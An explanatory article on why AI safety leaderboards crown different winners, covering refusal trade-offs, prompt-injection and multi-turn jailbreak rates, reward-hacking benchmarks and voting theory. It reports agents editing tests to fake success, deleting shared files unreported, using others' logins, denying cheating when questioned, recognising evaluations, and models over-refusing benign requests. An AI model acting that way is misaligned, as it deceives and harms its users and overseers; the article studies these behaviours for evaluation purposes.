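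A business that wants to put a model in front of its customers can add a filter to an open model, which can change the winner. Suppose an open model refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 97% of harmless ones, while a proprietary model refuses 88% and answers 96%. With a weight of 0.6 on refusals, the open model loses by 86.8 to 91.2. The business then adds a classifier that blocks half of the harmful requests the open model would have answered and 2% of the harmless ones. The open model's figures become 90% and 95%, and it wins with 92.0. The business would be right to prefer the open model, even though the index would rank the proprietary one higher.

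### Weights for different buyers

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tests open and proprietary models as users would encounter them, with the providers' content filters left on. The platform has run 46 tests on more than 120 models, grouped into nine areas that include jailbreak resistance, over-refusal, hallucination, fairness and privacy. Users of the platform can set weights for different priorities.

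One of the models scored 99.3 for safety alignment but refused about one in three benign requests, a more extreme version of the FORTRESS trade-off. With nine areas, though, "safety" no longer has a single weight. GPT-5 came first overall, 3.8 points above its predecessor, but scored 21.7 points lower than that model on privacy. If the overall score is a plain average of the nine areas, GPT-5 must have gained an average of about 7 points in the other eight. The crossing-point formula then gives a privacy weight of 7/(7 + 21.7), or about 0.24. A clinic that gave privacy more than about a quarter of the weight, and split the rest evenly, would do better to keep the older model.

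Deniz and colleagues tested how much weights matter by re-ranking the models from the viewpoints of six kinds of stakeholder and then with 10,000 random sets of weights. The broad tiers held up, but the order within each tier changed. This fits the FORTRESS results, where no sensible weight puts a model first if others beat it on both scores, but small changes can decide between closely matched models. Most buyers therefore have good reason to treat a composite ranking as a shortlist.

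Stability under random weights is weaker evidence for a buyer with one overriding concern. If every set of weights for the nine areas was equally likely, only about 3.5% put more than half the weight on any single area. A ranking can therefore hold in nearly all of the 10,000 trials and still be wrong for a hospital that cares mainly about privacy.

### Prompt mix on Arena

Arena's rankings have no explicit weights, so how much each subject counts depends on how many prompts visitors send about it. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, from April to July 2025, by the subject of the prompt. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons, although the responses were often almost the same. In at least 205 prompts, visitors asked how many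 r's there are in "strawberry".

For many subjects, the ranking hardly differed from the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, for example, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

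Jung and colleagues built an interface in which users choose the subjects they care about, give each one a weight and see how the ranking changes. Users can also read the prompts behind each subject, which matters because a label like "health" might cover anything from sore muscles to chemotherapy. In their example, a team that makes a tutoring app removes the programming prompts and gives more weight to explanations for teenagers. The researchers tried the interface with only ten practitioners, so it is too early to say whether it leads to better choices. Narrow subjects have fewer votes, so a company that picks three small ones may get a ranking that is mostly noise.

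Changing the mix of subjects doesn't change how voters judge answers. In mathematics comparisons where one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. Minimax-m1 came first in the votes on mathematics but fourth in accuracy. Giving mathematics more weight therefore makes the ranking depend more on how much people like a model's mathematical answers, which is related to their accuracy but not the same.

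Giving harmful prompts more weight can help or hurt the safest models, depending on the criterion used to judge the answers. On FORTRESS, adding harmful prompts helps these models because the judges mark harmful answers down. On Arena, voters mark refusals down, even when the request is toxic. In the earlier example based on Pasch's data, a model that refuses 3% of prompts wins 48.9% of the decisive votes against an otherwise equal opponent. If someone reweighted the prompts so that half of them led to refusals, its share would fall to 32%. A user who gave dangerous subjects more weight on Arena to find a safer model would therefore be more likely to choose one that answers dangerous questions.

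## How different meanings of safety produce different winners

In the scores from FORTRESS and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, "safety" mostly means refusing harmful requests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, covers much more, and the winner varies across its 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, or cheating on a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most, in 62.8%. Another measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the most resistant model, with an attack success rate of 2.3%.

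No model can have won both the reward hacking test and the prompt injection test. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top seven places on reward hacking, so Gemini 4 Argon is eighth at best. Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the two best results on prompt injection, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra third at best. These results don't show one model going from worst to best, because Gemini 3.8 Flash and Argon are different models.

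### Five things people call safety

Suppose the owner of the old web server asks an AI agent to update it. The table gives one example failure for each meaning of "safety".

| Meaning of safety | Example of a failure | What evaluators measure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | The owner asks the agent to break into a competitor's server, and it does | How often the model helps, or how often attackers get past its safeguards |
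| Resisting hidden instructions | A web page about the update tells AI agents to send the administrator's password to a stranger, and the agent obeys | How often such attacks succeed |
| Not cheating | The update fails, and the agent edits the test so that it reports success | How often the agent takes a dishonest shortcut |
| Staying within authorized scope | The agent can't open the backup server, so it uses a colleague's login | How often the agent does something out of scope or prohibited |
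| Good conduct by the company | The developer finds these problems and tells nobody | The company's policies and practices |

Refusing a harmful request denies users what they want, but the agent's other failures usually hurt the user too. For example, if an agent fakes a test result, its owner still has an insecure server. Fixing these failures can therefore often make an agent both safer and more helpful.

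An agent can get a good safety score by achieving very little. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, so runs in which the agent gives up or is too weak to find a way to cheat count in its favor. A buyer also needs to know how many tasks the agent completed without cheating.

### How Gray Swan measures cheating

The term "reward hacking" comes from training. NIST, the US standards institute, uses it for models that settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Gray Swan applies it to trained agents carrying out tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test, which covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In one scenario, an agent has to free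 up space in a shared storage area. It deletes a 9,100 MB file that another team is still using and finishes without filing a report.

These are the results for eight of the 20 models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
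| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon is far larger than the gap between Neon and the best OpenAI model, so a buyer learns little from knowing only that a model comes from Google.

The order at the top is less certain. With 25 scenarios and five repeats, a model would have 125 runs, and one instance of cheating would add 0.8 points. There must be more runs, because 4.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, but the 0.3-point gap between Astra and Sol probably still comes from very few runs. In its press release, Gray Swan (2026) also gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, which don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, so one of those five may have done slightly better than the model in first place.

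The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. If the first model's one scenario involves deleting shared files, a company could avoid the problem by not letting it delete anything. The second model would be harder to guard against.

### Why CheatBench has a different leader

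CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in October 2026, also measures how often agents take shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was second with 39%, DeepSeek and Gemini were at 75%, and Grok was at 78%. Opus 5.5 cheated less often on Gray Swan's test but ranked behind four OpenAI models there.

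The dates explain part of this. Gray Swan's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is from 17 November, so the model was probably not available for CheatBench in October. But Gray Swan's press release also lists the older GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol among the models that cheat least, at no more than 9.5%. Since Muse Spark was second on CheatBench, any OpenAI model in that comparison must have cheated at least 39% of the time. If the Center for AI Safety included one of these older models, the tasks or the definition of cheating must differ substantially between the two tests.

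Longer tasks could explain why the rates on CheatBench are higher. If an agent has a probability $p$ of cheating at each opportunity, and the opportunities are independent, its probability of cheating at least once in $k$ opportunities is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With three opportunities, Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% gives a probability of 11.8%, close to its result on CheatBench. However, adding opportunities can't change the order of two models if each model's $p$ stays constant. The order can change only if the tests tempt the models in different ways.

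Safety evaluations seem to cover different kinds of misbehavior. IT Brew's examples for CheatBench include finding a hidden answer key and copying a competitor's work. Gray Swan's deleted-file example involves no answer key, and the agent harms a colleague instead of deceiving an examiner. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a May 2026 paper by Thaman, covers other shortcuts in 13 models, such as skipping a verification step or guessing the answer from data stored near the task. A model could be careful with other people's files and still look up an answer.

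Agents may not treat these shortcuts as cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports Thaman's finding that the model explained its reasoning explicitly in 72% of cases, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. CheatBench co-author Mantas Mazeika told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work, or not to look up answers online, can sometimes control cheating, but MIRI notes that agents sometimes ignore such instructions.

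The winner may therefore depend on whether the evaluator states the rules. Suppose model A cheats in 40% of runs when the prompt doesn't forbid cheating and in 2% when it does, while model B's rates are 15% and 10%. Model B wins without the rule and model A wins with it, so a company that writes careful instructions should prefer model A.

On both tests, Opus 5.5 is among the models that cheat least and Grok is among those that cheat most. Gemini's 75% on CheatBench is harder to compare, because IT Brew doesn't say which version was tested, and the rates for Gemini models on Gray Swan's test range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

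### Hidden instructions and the number of attempts

Gray Swan's published figure for prompt injection is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, while its figure for getting help with chemical or biological weapons is for a single attempt. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection, at 94.3%, which a 17% chance per attack would produce if the attacks were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% for chemical weapons is lower than Argon's 2.3% for prompt injection, but it would become 19% over 15 independent attempts.

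Real attacks aren't independent, because those that rely on the same weakness tend to succeed or fail together. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), posted in July, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The formula for independent attempts would have predicted 3.0% within 15.

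Opus 5 was the most resistant model in that comparison, at 2.0% against 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its figure is also lower than the 2.3% that put Argon first in December, but the two may come from different versions of the test, so they don't show that Opus 5 is still ahead. Leaders also change quickly. In an earlier Gray Swan prompt-injection competition with 13 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable and Claude Opus 4.5 the least.

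In that competition, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. An agent that sent the administrator's password to a stranger and then mentioned this in its report would have passed. This definition makes some sense, because a user who knows about the leak can change the password. But a buyer who considers the leak itself a failure would want a looser definition, which would count more attacks as successful.

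Companies' own figures are even harder to compare. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, which looks like an attack success rate of 3.7%. Anthropic reported a rate of 31.5% for an agent that uses a web browser. VentureBeat explains that OpenAI used known attacks in one setting, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapted to the model's behavior across 129 browser environments. Anthropic's test was harder, so ranking the two models by these numbers would penalize Anthropic for testing its model more thoroughly.

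### When the attacker is the user

A user can also try to talk a model out of a refusal, and the model's resistance depends on how long the user can keep trying. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes Cisco's tests of 15 proprietary models. The article calls the attacks prompt injection, but they include tricks a user would try, such as role play and splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with a single message and over a whole conversation.

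| Model | One message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 on single messages but loses to it in conversations. This reversal could be due to chance, because Cisco used 1,456 conversations for all 15 models, or about 97 each. The last column therefore reflects roughly 24 successful attacks on GPT-5.4 and 16 on Claude Opus 4.6.

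Two tests of resistance to users with bad intentions produce opposite winners when they compare Nova Micro and Grok. Nova Micro gave in to single-message attacks almost twice as often as Grok, but Grok gave in to attacks made over a conversation almost three times as often as Nova Micro. This reversal is much too large to be chance. Turning on reasoning lowered Grok's rate in conversations to 43.5%, which is still higher than Nova Micro's.

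Cisco's researchers argue that conversations are a better test than single messages because real attackers keep trying. This is true for a public chatbot. But if a program sends the model one customer message at a time and keeps no history, an attacker has little chance to build on earlier messages, so the single-message ranking is more relevant.

Gray Swan's public competitions let people attack models however they like. In the one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). Only 1,179 participants broke any model, but they averaged about 133 breaks each, for a total of 157,308. The rates may therefore partly reflect how often successful attackers reused an attack that worked. Each message also counts as an attempt, so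 a break that takes ten messages adds nine failures to the total.

### Unauthorized actions and false reports

The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as "cheating" when it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal, which is close to exceeding its authority. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterward, the models often did not admit it.

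Under this definition, deleting another team's file is cheating only if the task put the file off limits. Gray Swan's broader definition also covers actions that defeat the purpose of the task. An agent that follows every written rule but has poor judgement would do better on the institute's test than on Gray Swan's.

Cheating also distorts comparisons of ability. The research organization METR (2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how METR treats cheating.

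| Runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. A rival with a 20-hour horizon that never cheated would beat Sol if cheating counts as failure, and lose under the other two rules. The choice is similar to deciding whether to count refusals as failures or leave them out, except that counting a cheating run as a success credits the model for work it may not have done.

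Arena's Alignment Index covers both unauthorized actions and dishonest reports, but a model can do badly on both and still be popular with Arena's voters. A voter who doesn't check the web server will probably prefer a false claim that it is now secure to an admission that the update failed. Similarly, an agent that uses a colleague's login without permission may finish a job that a more careful agent has to abandon. The preference ranking and the Alignment Index should therefore differ most on tasks where users see only the agent's final report.

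### Grading the company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an index that grades companies instead of models, most recently in summer 2026. A company grade can cover conduct that a test of the model can't detect, such as hiding a bad result. For example, VentureBeat reports that Anthropic disclosed in its published documentation that one of its prompt-injection results was worse than an earlier model's, while OpenAI disclosed only a single score.

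Disclosure can also be selective. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi welcomes the length of Google's 217-page safety report but complains that it compares Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always wins. The report would score well if graded on the amount of material published, but might not if graded on fairness.

Buyers can't use a company's grade to choose a model, because models from the same company vary too much. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 put up little resistance to requests for help with terrorist attacks and bioweapons. OpenAI found the Claude models more vulnerable to some jailbreaks than its own models. A company grade is more useful to a regulator,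 or to a customer signing a long contract, since the company's practices will probably outlast its current models.

### Whether a single safety rank means anything

Sometimes the models rank in the same order on every measure. These are the tracker's results for three models released in November (lower is better).

| Model | Help with chemical weapons | Help with biological weapons | Reward hacking |
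|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Astra beats Sol and Sol beats Neon on every measure, so any weighted average of the measures ranks them in that order, and a single ranking is meaningful for these three models. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst both on prompt injection and in the November competition, so it would be hard to weight those two results in a way that made it look safe.

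A single rank means much less when models lead on different measures, and an average can then depend on a technical detail such as the number of attempts tested. Suppose model X cheats in 2% of runs and gives in to hidden instructions (prompt injection) 20% of the time within 15 attempts, while model Y cheats in 10% of runs and gives in 5% of the time. The averages are 11% for X and 7.5% for Y, so Y ranks as safer. If the evaluator instead reports prompt injection for one attempt, the rates fall to about 1.5% for X and 0.3% for Y, assuming independent attempts. The averages are then 1.7% and 5.2%, so X ranks as safer. The number of attempts affects how much prompt injection counts in the average, though the evaluator may not have thought of it as a weight.

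All these measures could also be wrong in the same direction. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon is much better than earlier models at recognizing that it is being evaluated, although the evidence on how much this affects its behavior is mixed. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could rank first on every benchmark. Anthropic makes the related point that designing simulated scenarios involves so many choices that no single research team can explore them all.

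There is still a good case for publishing a rank. Gray Swan points out that AI companies keep much of their own safety testing private, so outsiders can't compare the results. Few buyers will study 17 benchmarks for several models, and without a safety ranking they may choose by price or popularity. A public rank also gives companies a reason to fix a weakness that a competitor has already fixed. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) suggests there is a lot of room for such improvement, since FAR.AI found the safeguards of leading models very uneven.

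The publisher's independence matters more when readers focus mostly on one number. Gray Swan sells testing and protection to AI companies, and it developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full control over the findings. The poor results for Nvidia's model are some evidence that the partnership hasn't led to favorable treatment. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that companies can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

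A rank is most useful when tied to a particular job. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers should look first at prompt injection, where Argon leads. If the agent repairs software overnight with nobody watching, reward hacking matters more, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the better starting point. If strangers can write to the agent and nobody checks its work, the company needs to know how each model does on both tests.

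## How votes from people with different criteria add up

A test such as Gray Swan's applies one definition of cheating to every model, but voters on a public leaderboard each apply their own idea of a good response. The site adds up their votes without information about the criteria they used. As a result, a model can come first even though most voters prefer one of its rivals.

### A majority favorite in second place

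Suppose 100 people vote on three models. Model A answers almost everything, B refuses only clearly dangerous requests, and C refuses any request that might be dangerous. Of the voters, 55 mainly want an answer, so they rank A first, B second and C third. The other 45 want some caution, so they rank B first, C second and A third. If everyone votes once on each pair, B wins 72.5% of the votes in its comparisons, A wins 55% and C wins 22.5%.

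| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (permissive) | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B (balanced) | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C (cautious) | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A beats each rival 55 to 45, but B has the higher average win rate because it beats C every time and loses narrowly to A. A Bradley-Terry ranking of the same votes also puts B first, 92 Elo points ahead of A. That lead implies that B wins 63% of its comparisons with A, but B actually wins 45%.

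If C is removed, A leads B by 35 points, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B. Including C changed which of them won, even though no voter ranks C first.

A needs more than half the voters to win when only A and B are on the ballot, and more than two thirds when C is added. A second cautious model that voters treat exactly like C would increase that to three quarters. Voting theorists have known about both effects for some time. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that beats every rival may not come first in a Bradley-Terry ranking, and that duplicating a model can change the order of the others.

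The result also depends on how often voters compare each pair of models. If they compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compared either one with C, A would lead. Arena weights votes to stop frequently shown pairs from dominating, and this weighting would return the lead to B.

A company that has to give everyone the same model could reasonably choose B, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 people rank A last. The method doesn't favor caution. If 55 voters ranked C over B over A and 45 ranked B over A over C, the cautious model, C, would win both its matches and B would still come first. But in both cases, a reader would be wrong to take B's first place to mean that most people prefer it.

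### The Borda count

The average win rate in the table is equivalent to the Borda count, an old voting rule. Each voter gives two points to their favorite of three candidates, one to the next and none to the last. A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45. Dividing these totals by the maximum of 200 gives the averages in the table.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the connection is general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data that a learning method receives. It could be the rater's income, a passing mood, or whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. When such context is missing, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the alternatives by their Borda count:

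$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of alternatives and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to $b$, whatever criterion that rater uses.

The proof rests on a property of the fit. The total penalty is smallest when every alternative's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. With $\hat u$ for the fitted scores, and leaving out a small correction term that Siththaranjan and colleagues allow for, this means

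$$\sum_{c\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c))}}=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.45 for B and 1.10 for A. The left-hand side rises with an alternative's own score, so B must have a higher score than A. The fit can be very wrong about A against B because only the totals have to match. It offsets that error by giving B an 82% chance against C, when B actually wins every time.

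The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and no restriction on the score each alternative can receive. Real leaderboards meet these conditions only roughly. The theorem is about reward models, but the same mathematics applies when the alternatives are whole models instead of responses. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) applies it directly to leaderboards.

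A Borda count measures how often people prefer an option, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain 20 units, the average gain is 3.2 units, but the information loses the vote by 80 to 20. A dangerous answer can win in the same way if it is slightly more convenient for most people and disastrous for a few.

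Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any method that uses only people's choices between alternatives will, in some cases, rank those alternatives incorrectly by average benefit. The ranking is correct if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every alternative. Disagreement about safety doesn't meet this condition, because it raises some voters' opinion of a cautious model and lowers their opinion of a permissive one. The researchers also note that if votes were weighted by strength of preference, a small group with extreme preferences could outweigh everyone else.

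### Training on labels with two meanings

To see how a hidden criterion affects a reward model, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's comparisons from 2022. Raters had judged half of these on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the comparisons, without labels showing which criterion applied to each.

They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. One response in each pair was safe, and the other complied with the harmful request. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with raters about which of two responses was more helpful. The reward model in the last row scores responses cautiously, using a method explained below.

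| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The reward model trained on both kinds of label kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness, but it scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count. The harmful response is often the more helpful one, so the helpfulness labels count in its favor.

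Anthropic's researchers had found that mixing helpfulness and safety data largely worked. The results are compatible because the wording of an ordinary prompt is usually good evidence of which criterion applies. A jailbreak prompt disguises a harmful request as an ordinary one, such as a request for an encyclopedia article, so the reward model can't rely on that evidence.

The researchers propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed about responses of that kind. In one version of the method, the response explained 53% of the variation in scores when helpfulness and harmlessness labels were mixed, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone. So researchers can detect from the data that raters used more than one criterion, even if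 nobody recorded which.

In the last row of the table, each response's score is the first percentile of its range. When the same reward model used the average instead, it scored the harmful response higher 32.1% of the time, so the whole improvement came from the cautious scoring. Using the low end means that a response must do acceptably well on both criteria. This rule is sensible for safety, but it is also a weighting that the evaluator chose.

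### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A different voting rule would avoid some of these problems and create others. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent order for every possible set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
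- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda count and Bradley-Terry rankings both violate the third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is why C could change the order of A and B.

Majority voting on each pair satisfies the third condition but can fail to give a consistent order. If 40 people rank A over B over C, 35 rank B over C over A, and 25 rank C over A over B, then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Every model loses to another, so there is no winner. This can't happen if voters differ only in how much caution they want and always prefer the model closer to their ideal. The last group of 25 ranks the cautious model, C, first and the permissive one, A, second, so they must also care about something else, such as writing style.

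Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so using scores instead may avoid the problem. With a rubric, a voter can record that A is slightly better than B and that C is very bad. But adding up the scores makes sense only if one person's 4 out of 5 means about the same as another's, and nobody can check that directly.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest giving up the single ranking. They start from a "maximal lottery", which picks a model at random for each request, with probabilities chosen so that no rival beats the lottery on average. In the example with 55 and 45 voters, it always picks A, however many copies of C there are. But if six of the 55 changed sides, it would always pick B. Their alternative, the "robust lottery", chooses the probabilities that give the worst-off group of users the best result. With the permissive and cautious voters as the two groups, it picks A and B equally often.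 Both groups then get a win rate of at least 25% against any rival. Always using A, or always using B, would leave one group with a win rate of 0% against the other model.

The researchers divided Arena votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average, while the robust lottery sometimes also picked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Few companies would want to assign models to customers at random, so the robust lottery is more useful as a shortlist that includes the favorites of smaller groups.

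### Who the voters are

If criteria differ between groups, a leaderboard's winner depends on who votes. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose the topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations on personal values and some on controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

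In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each quality between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. Value alignment averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides. People seem to agree on the criteria that matter for a recipe or a travel plan, but not on those that matter for a question about abortion.

The rankings varied with both the people and the subject. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B, another small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in ordinary conversations, and Claude 2 did the opposite. (Kirk and colleagues used a method other than Bradley-Terry, based on a simulated walk from model to model that tends to move towards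 winners.)

Some of the regional differences are probably noise. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants, chance alone made the order of the top ten models uncertain. People in different places also raise different subjects, so a model may rank lower in a region because of what people ask there. The researchers balanced the types of conversation, but this only partly solves the problem.

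They also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. A model chosen by 100 American men tended to suit other Americans less well than one chosen by a representative sample. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole population was at least as good as with a representative sample, but people who weren't white were worse off, which the average didn't show. Even the most popular model in the American sample was the top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared, usually alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

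HUMAINE, a newer leaderboard from the research-recruitment company Prolific, has enough participants to compare groups more reliably. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and 28 models, mostly from 2025. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then chose an overall winner and judged four separate qualities, including "Trust, Ethics & Safety". The researchers adjusted the results to match census data. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has an interest in showing that representative samples matter.

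Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model by this measure. Age divided people most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A leaderboard with mostly young voters could therefore have a different winner from one with a representative sample.

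Participants called 65% of comparisons a tie on trust, ethics and safety, but only about 10% a tie on the overall winner. That is expected when most requests are harmless, but so many ties make it hard to rank models on safety. If each tie counts as half a win, a model that won two thirds of the decided comparisons would have a win rate of 56% on safety and 65% overall. The safety votes also record how safe a model seemed to the person talking to it, not how it responds to an attacker.

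Scale AI's SEAL Showdown is another leaderboard designed to show results by group. Smaller groups have fewer votes, so their scores have wider margins of error. In an overall table with models up to late 2025, Scale AI lists between 7,423 and 23,844 votes per model. If the votes for the model with the fewest were split evenly among ten groups, each group would have about 740, and the uncertainty in the model's score within each group would be about three times as large. Prolific mentions participants from other regions on its *HUMAINE* page, but the 22 groups in its core study cover only the United States and Britain. Grouping voters by age or nationality also doesn't separate them by the criteria they use, since two people of the same age can disagree about whether a refusal was right, and a breakdown by age will average their votes together.

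### Mistakes, chance and manipulation

A vote can also be unusual because someone clicked the wrong button or wanted a particular model to win. More votes reduce the effect of random mistakes, but they don't settle a real disagreement. If 55% of people prefer A and 45% don't, collecting more votes will measure that split more precisely but won't change it.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. Both were losses by a top GPT-4 model to models that ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually strong effect on the fitted scores. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pushes it up.

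The finding has limited practical importance because the two models that changed places were both versions of GPT-4, so close together that their order hardly mattered. The researchers also had to search for the two most influential votes. When they removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other eight datasets they tested, it stayed the same every time. Professional basketball rankings can also depend on a few results, though few people would call those results meaningless. Removing 17 selected games from a set of 109,892 changed the top team.

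MT-bench, an older test with 80 fixed questions, was much more stable. Its leader changed only after 92 of 3,355 expert judgements were removed. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the expert judges and the carefully written questions. The number of models may matter as much, because MT-bench compared only six, which leaves fewer close contests.

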